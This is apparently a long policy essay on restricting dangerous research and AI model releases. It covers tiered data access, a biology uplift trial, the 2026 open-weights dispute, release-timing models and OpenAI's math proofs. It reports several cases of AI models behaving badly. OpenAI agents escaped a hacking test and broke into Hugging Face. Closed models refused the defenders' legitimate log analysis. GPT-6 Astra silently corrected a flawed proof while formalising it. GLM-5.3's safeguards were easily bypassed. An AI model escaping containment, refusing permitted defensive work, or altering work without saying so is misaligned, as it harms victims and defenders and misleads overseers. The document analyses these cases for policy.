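The restrictions would be especially hard to manage during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly can save many lives. Officials would have to decide quickly, just after the pathogen had proved dangerous. They could not effectively restore the restrictions afterwards, because scientists everywhere would already have copies of the data.

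### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

Any such system needs someone to decide which scientists may see the restricted material. No one had that role in 2011, which caused difficulties when two teams submitted papers about H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made forms of the virus that spread more easily between mammals. They wanted to know whether such a virus could arise naturally, and which changes health officials should watch for.

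That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Many scientists agreed that flu researchers and health officials in affected countries should still get those details. But no organisation had the job of choosing the recipients, and there was no accepted way to keep the details from spreading further. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

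The board then examined revised versions and changed its advice in March. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full within three months. The board could only advise journals to publish a paper in full or to cut parts of it, and a paper without its methods would have been hard for other scientists to use. A working system of tiered access would have given the board another option.

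### Who may see the Wittmann paper's data

*Science* accepted such a system in October 2025, when it published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues. Wittmann and Horvitz work at Microsoft, where Horvitz is chief scientific officer. A person who designs a protein on a computer usually needs a company to make the DNA for it, and many of these companies use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers found that freely available AI design programs could alter known dangerous proteins so that the screening software did not reliably recognise them.

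The researchers discovered the weakness in late 2023 while preparing for a workshop. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council read the work there and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it. As computer-security researchers do with an unrepaired software fault, the researchers worked confidentially with the companies and biosecurity groups to improve the software. They did this for ten months and announced the weakness only after the improvements were in wide use. The improved software recognised almost all the altered proteins that seemed most likely to be harmful. This is an estimate, because nobody made the proteins to test whether they worked.

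By Shevlane and Dafoe's standards, this was a good case for disclosure. A fairly small number of companies could install a fix, and the fix greatly reduced the danger without ordinary people having to change their behavior. Withholding the design programs would not have worked, since they were already public.

After the repair, the researchers still had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to reduce the risk. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it. The researchers then had to find a way to give the journal enough detail without giving it to attackers.

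The researchers published their findings but deposited the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, as Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. A scientist who wants access must give IBBIS a name, an affiliation and an intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

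The system also has rules for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for passing it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the service running permanently. Without lasting funds, a restriction meant to be selective could end up blocking everyone after a few years because nobody was left to answer requests.

Readers without approval can still learn that the weakness existed, roughly how the researchers tested for it, and how much the repair helped. They can judge the reasoning, but only approved scientists can rerun the full analysis. If an approved scientist found a serious error, the confidentiality agreement might make it hard to publish all the evidence, and other readers would have to take part of the criticism on trust. IBBIS also receives money from the employer of some of the paper's authors. This gives it good reason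 to explain its refusals and let applicants appeal, although it doesn't show that the committee is biased. Readers are still better off than they were with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, when there was no procedure for getting the code.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information, and it hopes other fields will copy the arrangement. A committee can reasonably assess access requests for one paper, but it would need many more staff to handle requests for hundreds of papers. Slow reviews would matter more to young researchers on short contracts than to large laboratories.

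Developers already run similar checks for access to biological models. *Request for Research Access*, from the American research organisation Biohub, is an application form for scientists whose work involves restricted keywords or sequences, with a review time of up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to describe themselves and their planned uses of its models, and directs those that need its most capable biological models to a separate programme. In both cases the developer decides who gets access, so a scientist who wants to study the system's faults needs the developer's permission. The endowed non-profit in the Wittmann case avoids some of this conflict of interest.

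Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a more general approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. As *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains, they would set access to each AI tool according to its risk, whereas the Biosecurity Data Levels grade the data. The two proposals could work together, since controlling access to a tool achieves little if people can build another from open data.

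### A trial with 153 novices

All these restrictions are based on the assumption that AI could substantially help people with dangerous biology. Language models outperform experts on some written tests about laboratory work, which suggests that it could. But a person with good written instructions may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory work.

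Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represented the steps of making a virus. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

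The main result was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison measures marginal risk because the internet-only group had the resources already available without AI.

With so few successes, the trial's results are consistent with language models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, and a separate group of experts and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from about 7% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only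 a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though even this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with language models completed the step. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

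The main result also has the same weakness as the strict scores that make abilities look emergent. Suppose a person has a 40% chance of completing each of a project's three stages, independently of the others. The chance of finishing all three is 6.4%, close to the rates in the trial. If better assistance raised the chance at each stage to 60%, the overall chance would be 21.6%, and at 80% it would be 51.2%. The real tasks were neither equally hard nor independent, but steady improvement on each could still produce a sudden rise in the number of people who finish. A low completion rate in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what the rate would be with a better model.

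How far the result applies to later models also depends on why people failed. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required them to analyse DNA sequences, though Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make significantly fewer errors of this kind. Other difficulties came from the participants. Two in five of those with language models never uploaded a picture to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People will probably learn to use the models better, but their need for hands-on practice may change more slowly.

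Most of the models in the trial dated from the first half of 2025. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, or of what people could achieve with models connected to automated laboratory equipment. They also tested only beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about people who can nearly do the work already.

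Participants in the trial had some advantages that a beginner working alone would lack. They had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. The result is therefore good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots could quickly turn an ordinary person into a capable virologist. It is much weaker evidence about a trained biologist with a 2026 model, the kind of user a review committee would find hardest to tell apart from a legitimate applicant.

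## Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter of 2026

Skilled people using recent models are also the main worry in computer security, and in July 2026 that worry led to a public dispute over open weights. Over about two weeks, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a Chinese company announced an open-weight model close to the best American ones, and the leading AI companies argued over whether governments should restrict such models.

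### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when its agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI later identified an unreleased research model, IM1, as the main driver of the attack.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyze records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and work out what had happened and which credentials were affected. They first tried leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests as an attempted attack because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running it on their own machines also kept the sensitive records inside Hugging Face. Commey says Hugging Face did not name the closed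 models, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

More capable models than GLM-5.2 were available. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. But GLM-5.2 did the work the defenders needed, which made it more useful to them than a more capable model that refused.

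The incident is good evidence that safeguards can hinder legitimate defence during an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because defenders could get help in other ways. Commey suggests that developers could offer an emergency mode to verified responders, or that a responder could keep a vetted model on its own machines without its public release. Hugging Face itself recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a self-hosted model ready for requests the hosted ones refuse. Nobody ran the same analysis on both open and closed models, so it is unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed or how often closed models refuse such requests.

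### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

On July 16, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot offered it through its own service immediately and published the weights on July 27. The company said K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at some tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests of cyber skills.

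Few people can run such a model themselves. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips, so a small hospital that downloads the weights may be unable to use them. A criminal working alone may also be unable to use the model, unless another company offers it as a service.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that K3 alarmed Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. The aims were to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead. Officials also weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).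 The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3.

The industry had reason to take the reports seriously. According to Forlini, the administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June, citing security concerns.

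### The companies' letter

On July 24 a group of companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It initially had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with organising the letter and counts 235 signatories by August 2.

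Much of the letter is about economics. Its signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training a model or depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

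Their safety argument assumes that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They also argue that many independent teams will find and repair more weaknesses than one company's staff can. Closed models are not safe by default, since someone may break into them or misuse them, and they may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, one failure affects a great many users. Hugging Face had just been attacked by AI agents that a closed developer had lost control of.

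The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The signatories do not think this justifies a prohibition and prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That preference fits badly with the concession, because if a release is hard to reverse, a government that waits for a demonstrated harm will act only after copies have spread widely. The Montréal Declaration's prudence principle, which requires someone to show that misuse is likely, has the same weakness.

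The comparison with open-source software is only partly sound. As Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out, a software patch removes a vulnerability completely and spreads quickly. No such patch exists for a dangerous capability in a model that people have downloaded. But if the danger is that a model finds vulnerabilities in other software, defenders can use the same model to find and patch them. The letter's argument is therefore strongest in computer security and harder to apply to biology.

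### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On July 27 it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses, strengthen competition.

He had two main fears and thought a ban would help with neither. The greater one was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. He thought this danger was the same whether or not the government published its models, and that the worst model might be one trained in secret. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves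 would have serious faults in their goals. He thought open models may carry more of this risk, because developers can hardly monitor or restrain them and cannot withdraw them. But he thought banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals from doing so.

Amodei instead proposed tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Developers would test for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He thought people should test whether an open model is more dangerous than a closed one rather than assume the answer. He also thought testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government might cooperate to prevent biological attacks, since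 that is in its own interest.

He disagreed with the letter about defence. He thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a dangerous virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. Giving more defenders the same model would not remove this difference, because much of the delay comes from manufacturing vaccines and getting them to people.

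An advantage of mandatory testing is that it does not depend on a model's origin or how its developer releases it. It also addresses the letter's weakest point, because the testing happens while the developer can still decide not to publish the model. However, it is hard to decide what to do when the results are unclear. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026 when, after extensive evaluations, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

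Amodei's post has no rule for unclear test results. The developer of a closed model can release it and watch what people do. With an open model, a regulator that passes unclear results may permit a disaster, while one that fails them comes close to the ban that Amodei opposes. Tests before release also measure only the model, not how quickly hospitals or power companies will install fixes, which matters just as much for whether defenders keep up.

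### *Pacing the Frontier*

The next day, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison describes their concern as intense competition combined with AI that speeds up AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI scientist who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

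OpenAI signed a letter against restrictions on open models, and within days its chief scientist signed a statement asking for ways to slow AI development. The statement came from employees and did not bind the company, but even one person could support both without contradiction. The letter is about who may use existing models, while the statement is about how fast companies build stronger ones. The statement also asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown.

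The two positions conflict if open models become good enough to automate AI research. During an agreed slowdown, inspectors could visit a few companies that run closed models in known data centres, but they could not easily find every group that had downloaded the weights and had enough chips to continue the work. Anyone who had supported both documents would then have to give up part of one.

### What each side stands to gain

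Forlini doubted that anyone took a position on principle alone. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and may need these customers more if OpenAI and Anthropic succeed in building their own chips. Replit sells a programming service based on other companies' models, so it benefits when those models get cheaper, and its president openly welcomed the price pressure. OpenAI, which had to work closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

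Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a ban on free competitors would help it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His opposition to a ban counts against the accusation, but the measures he did support would still impede Chinese rivals, and a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small one that has just reached the threshold.

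Commey points out that a developer who sells access earns money from restriction even when it gives no protection. A developer can also gain too much from publishing, for example by making a competitor's product worthless while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Commercial motives thus push companies toward both restriction and publication, and they are weak evidence of which policy is safer.

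### Marginal risk and the testing of gpt-oss

One way to judge a release on safety alone is by its marginal risk, the measure OpenAI used in 2019 when it published the second-smallest GPT-2. Kapoor and colleagues applied this idea to open models in 2024. In Commey's summary, they argued that the risk of an open model must be measured against its substitutes. They named easy customisation and weak monitoring as the features that produce both the benefits and the harms of open models.

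The result depends on what the new open model is compared with. It may help an attacker much more than a web search would. Compared with a closed model of the same ability, it mainly adds the freedom to use the model unsupervised. If a similar open model is already available, the new one may add almost nothing. Zhang notes that people often struggle to agree on a common baseline, which makes their results hard to compare.

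OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first large open-weight language model since GPT-2. Because anyone could alter the model after release, OpenAI estimated the worst case by fine-tuning it as an adversary might and measuring what it could do. According to Zhang, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

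According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities but published the weights anyway. The comparison with other open models partly supports that decision, because an attacker without gpt-oss could have used one of those. But if every developer makes the same comparison, each release raises the baseline for the next. Such tests also cover only the alterations the developer tried. O'Brien had judged data filtering by what chatbots could do in 2025, and his second thoughts about it show how quickly better tools can make such an estimate outdated.

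### How far open models lag behind

A closed developer's restraint is effective only until someone publishes a model of similar ability, so it matters how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Epoch AI estimated the lag in 2024 at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's more recent estimate is about four months.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks by finding an older closed model that performed about as well as the best open one. On short tasks that test a single skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. AISI had earlier found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September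 2025.

Price may matter as much as ability. Commey quotes the institute's estimates that one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. These estimates are based on the models' advertised prices, so they leave out the attacker's labour and all other expenses. The institute regarded its evidence from long simulations as weaker because it had only a few of them.

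The lag is also an average across releases, and some people wait longer than others. An intelligence agency might steal a closed model's weights within weeks of its completion. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software may have no access to a comparable model until well after an open one is released, because she cannot afford to run it.

### Waiting when a rival will publish

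The earlier example of the value of waiting assumed that nobody else would release an equivalent model. Under that assumption, releasing immediately was worth −2 on average and waiting was worth 6.4.

Suppose instead that a rival is certain to publish an equivalent model just after the wait. If such models are harmful, the rival's model causes the same loss, so the developer's discovery no longer prevents it. With a 20% chance of a loss of 60, the average loss is 12. Waiting still lowers the benefit from 10 to 8, so it is worth 8 − 12, or −4. That is worse than the −2 from releasing at once, because people get the benefit later and suffer the same harm.

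The calculation changes if defenders use the time to prepare. If their preparations halve the average loss of 12, waiting is worth 8 − 6, or 2, which is better than releasing at once. Waiting is the better choice whenever defenders prevent more than a sixth of the loss, because that outweighs the lost benefit of 2.

A developer is seldom certain what its rivals will do. If one of them publishes with probability r, and defenders gain nothing from the wait, waiting is worth 6.4 × (1 − r) − 4r, which exceeds −2 when r is below about 81%. The argument that someone else will publish anyway therefore justifies releasing a model only if the developer is quite sure that a rival will publish and also believes that the delay wouldn't help defenders. After July 2026 it was easier to be sure about rivals than in 2019, at least for models six months behind the best.

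### Whom withholding delays

Commey's welfare model also accounts for who is delayed. It distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic adversaries, who would use a model only if it were easy to get; and a large, scattered population of defenders. When a developer withholds its model, adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute, which they might build, steal, buy or download from a competitor.

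In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its chance of having one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt) and its average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 61% of these adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. An open release on the first day would have given everyone access, adding 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders.

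If a model is equally useful to defenders and adversaries, withholding it favours whichever group finds substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster, and a release adds about 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. Opportunistic attackers rarely find a substitute, so a release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Commey therefore does not treat the advantage that restriction can give adversaries as an argument for publishing.

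He then compares four policies by a single score, which adds up benefits and harms over time and gives less weight to the distant future. The score includes a one-off penalty for open releases because nobody can withdraw them. He also recalculates the score for 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Score with baseline values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | −1.07 | 31.3% |
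| Open weights at once, with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Access only through a controlled service | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights at once, with few restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

Safeguards help in this model even though skilled users can remove them, because they still deter opportunistic misuse. Controlled access wins in 38.2% of the combinations with the most opportunistic misuse, but in only 2.5% of those with the least.

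Commey also derives the chance that chosen defenders have protection working before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and early access lasts τ years, the chance is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). With his baseline μ of 2.5, defenders need about five months on average. A four-month head start then succeeds 50% of the time, and a seven-month one 63%. If defenders need two years on average, a four-month head start succeeds only 13% of the time. A developer can act on this part of the theory most easily, since it can choose partners who repair things quickly and help them do it.

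The scores are much less reliable than the reasoning. Commey made up the values to illustrate the argument, and he lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long real defenders take to get a usable substitute. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of cases, but this rose to 32.3% when he allowed a wider range of values and fell to 7.7% with a narrower range. The percentages therefore do not measure how likely a policy is to be right.

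The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently. That fits theft or private development, but when Moonshot published K3's weights, both groups could download the same model on the same day. The outcome then depended on who could put it to use first. Commey examines such delays separately and finds that an immediate release with safeguards beats early access for defenders only if defenders can put the model to effective use faster than sophisticated adversaries can. The simple waiting example has the opposite fault, because it treats a rival's release as a single event for everyone and ignores attackers who already had something just as good.

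### GLM-5.3

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model through early access. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* quotes Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted cyber model, at identifying software faults (84.5% against 83.8%) but clearly worse at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). Nobody had independently verified these figures.

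Three days after the announcement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models whose cyber skills are close to the best. In July he had told Forlini and other journalists that "having more models is a good thing". The two remarks are compatible if he is concerned only about open models above a certain level of capability, which would put his position close to Amodei's.

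Z.ai then published the weights. The licence is permissive, though noze's *GLM-5.3* says that Z.ai reserves the right to review some uses by very large companies, which puts the model outside the official definition of open source. Z.ai had promised to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. It can enforce that limit on its own service but not on copies that other people run.

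On September 29 Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April and made available only to trusted defenders. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test of exploiting faults in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

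Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding because it was assessing a competitor's product. The computing power needed to run GLM-5.3 limits private use, but less than for K3, because the model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many. People can also rent it. Kumari reports that a smaller version combined two known faults into a working attack for about $20 at Z.ai's prices, with 20 minutes of human attention.

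Other testers broadly agree that GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model for cyberattacks and that closed models remain ahead. The US government estimated that it was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview is therefore fair, as long as readers know that Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model.

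By limiting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave its partners between four and five months before an open model could do something similar. Fasano and colleagues say that the partners used this access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders therefore used the time, though this figure does not show how many vulnerabilities they repaired or how many of the repairs users installed. People outside the programme benefited only from repairs to software they used. Saxe had complained about this after the release of GLM-5.2, arguing in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could now run capable agents out of sight while most defenders had no access to Mythos.

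### Policy in Washington and Beijing

In late July the Trump administration was close to finishing a framework under which companies would submit their most advanced models for review before release. Forlini notes that the framework would be voluntary. American policy had supported open models since the AI Action Plan of July 2025, so a general ban would have been awkward. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, argued that restrictions would threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. Its essay cites the Hugging Face attack as a case where open models helped, but wrongly names Claude as the attacker.

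A ban that applied only to American users would have left the models available elsewhere and affected many American developers. Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute.

The Chinese government could do more, because it can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not regard K3 or GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk. In a speech on July 17, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing but also for "security and controllability", and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance them. Open models bring Chinese companies attention and foreign users, which helps when a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve everyone themselves. Webster thinks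 a cyber threat to China's own interests might lead to a ban, but he doubts that fear of political dissent would, since the authorities already watch the domestic internet closely.

Several groups have proposed rules between a ban and unlimited release. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, would let developers publish more of a model as they show that it is safe, and release the weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They complain that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Their proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, so Krueger's objection that tests cannot establish safety applies to it. Unless the rule specifies how much evidence is enough, developers and regulators will disagree about every capable model.

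The Manhattan Institute proposes that the United States give leading laboratories the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had passed each one. Developers could then plan around American models and would have less reason to choose Chinese ones. The institute admits that the models must be good enough to compete, safe enough to publish and not so good that rivals could use them to copy the laboratories' best work, and that few models may meet all three conditions. If open Chinese models stay about four months behind the frontier, an American laboratory would have to publish a fairly recent model for anyone to prefer it, which would leave the evaluators little time to examine it.

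## Results published from models kept private

A developer can also keep a model private and publish only what the model produces. Outsiders then have to judge the results without running the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had neither released nor named.

### The 722 manuscripts

In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, put the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and took responsibility for their correctness. In September it announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. Mint's *What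 is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes OpenAI's answer, a spiralling vortex whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

The October manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis implies that no zero has a real part above 1/2. The claimed proof by OpenAI's model would establish a weaker bound of 7/8.

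OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, and it found one within a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs. Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

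### What a proof in Lean establishes

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. An author can still leave a gap by writing "sorry" or add an unproved assumption as an axiom, so a reader must also check for both. A proof that passes both checks is very unlikely to contain a slip like the wrong sign. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 main results have one.

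Someone still has to check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the announcement. In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI says it proved statements C and D of the Clay Institute's formulation. Both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's solution uses one. A person who reads only that "fluids can blow up" might wrongly think the result applies to a fluid with no outside force.

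A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it is supposed to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the researchers asked for a Lean version of their argument, the model corrected the factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

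They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs m + 5. Both arguments add up contributions from waves of every frequency in two dimensions. The number of frequencies of size about r is proportional to r. In the paper, each contributes about 1/r³, so together they contribute about 1/r², and the total over all sizes is finite. The Lean proof instead uses contributions of about 1/r⁴, which requires the extra derivative. Lean has therefore checked a weaker estimate than the one in the paper. The Lean version's bound on pressure also contains an additional quantity and uses a different argument.

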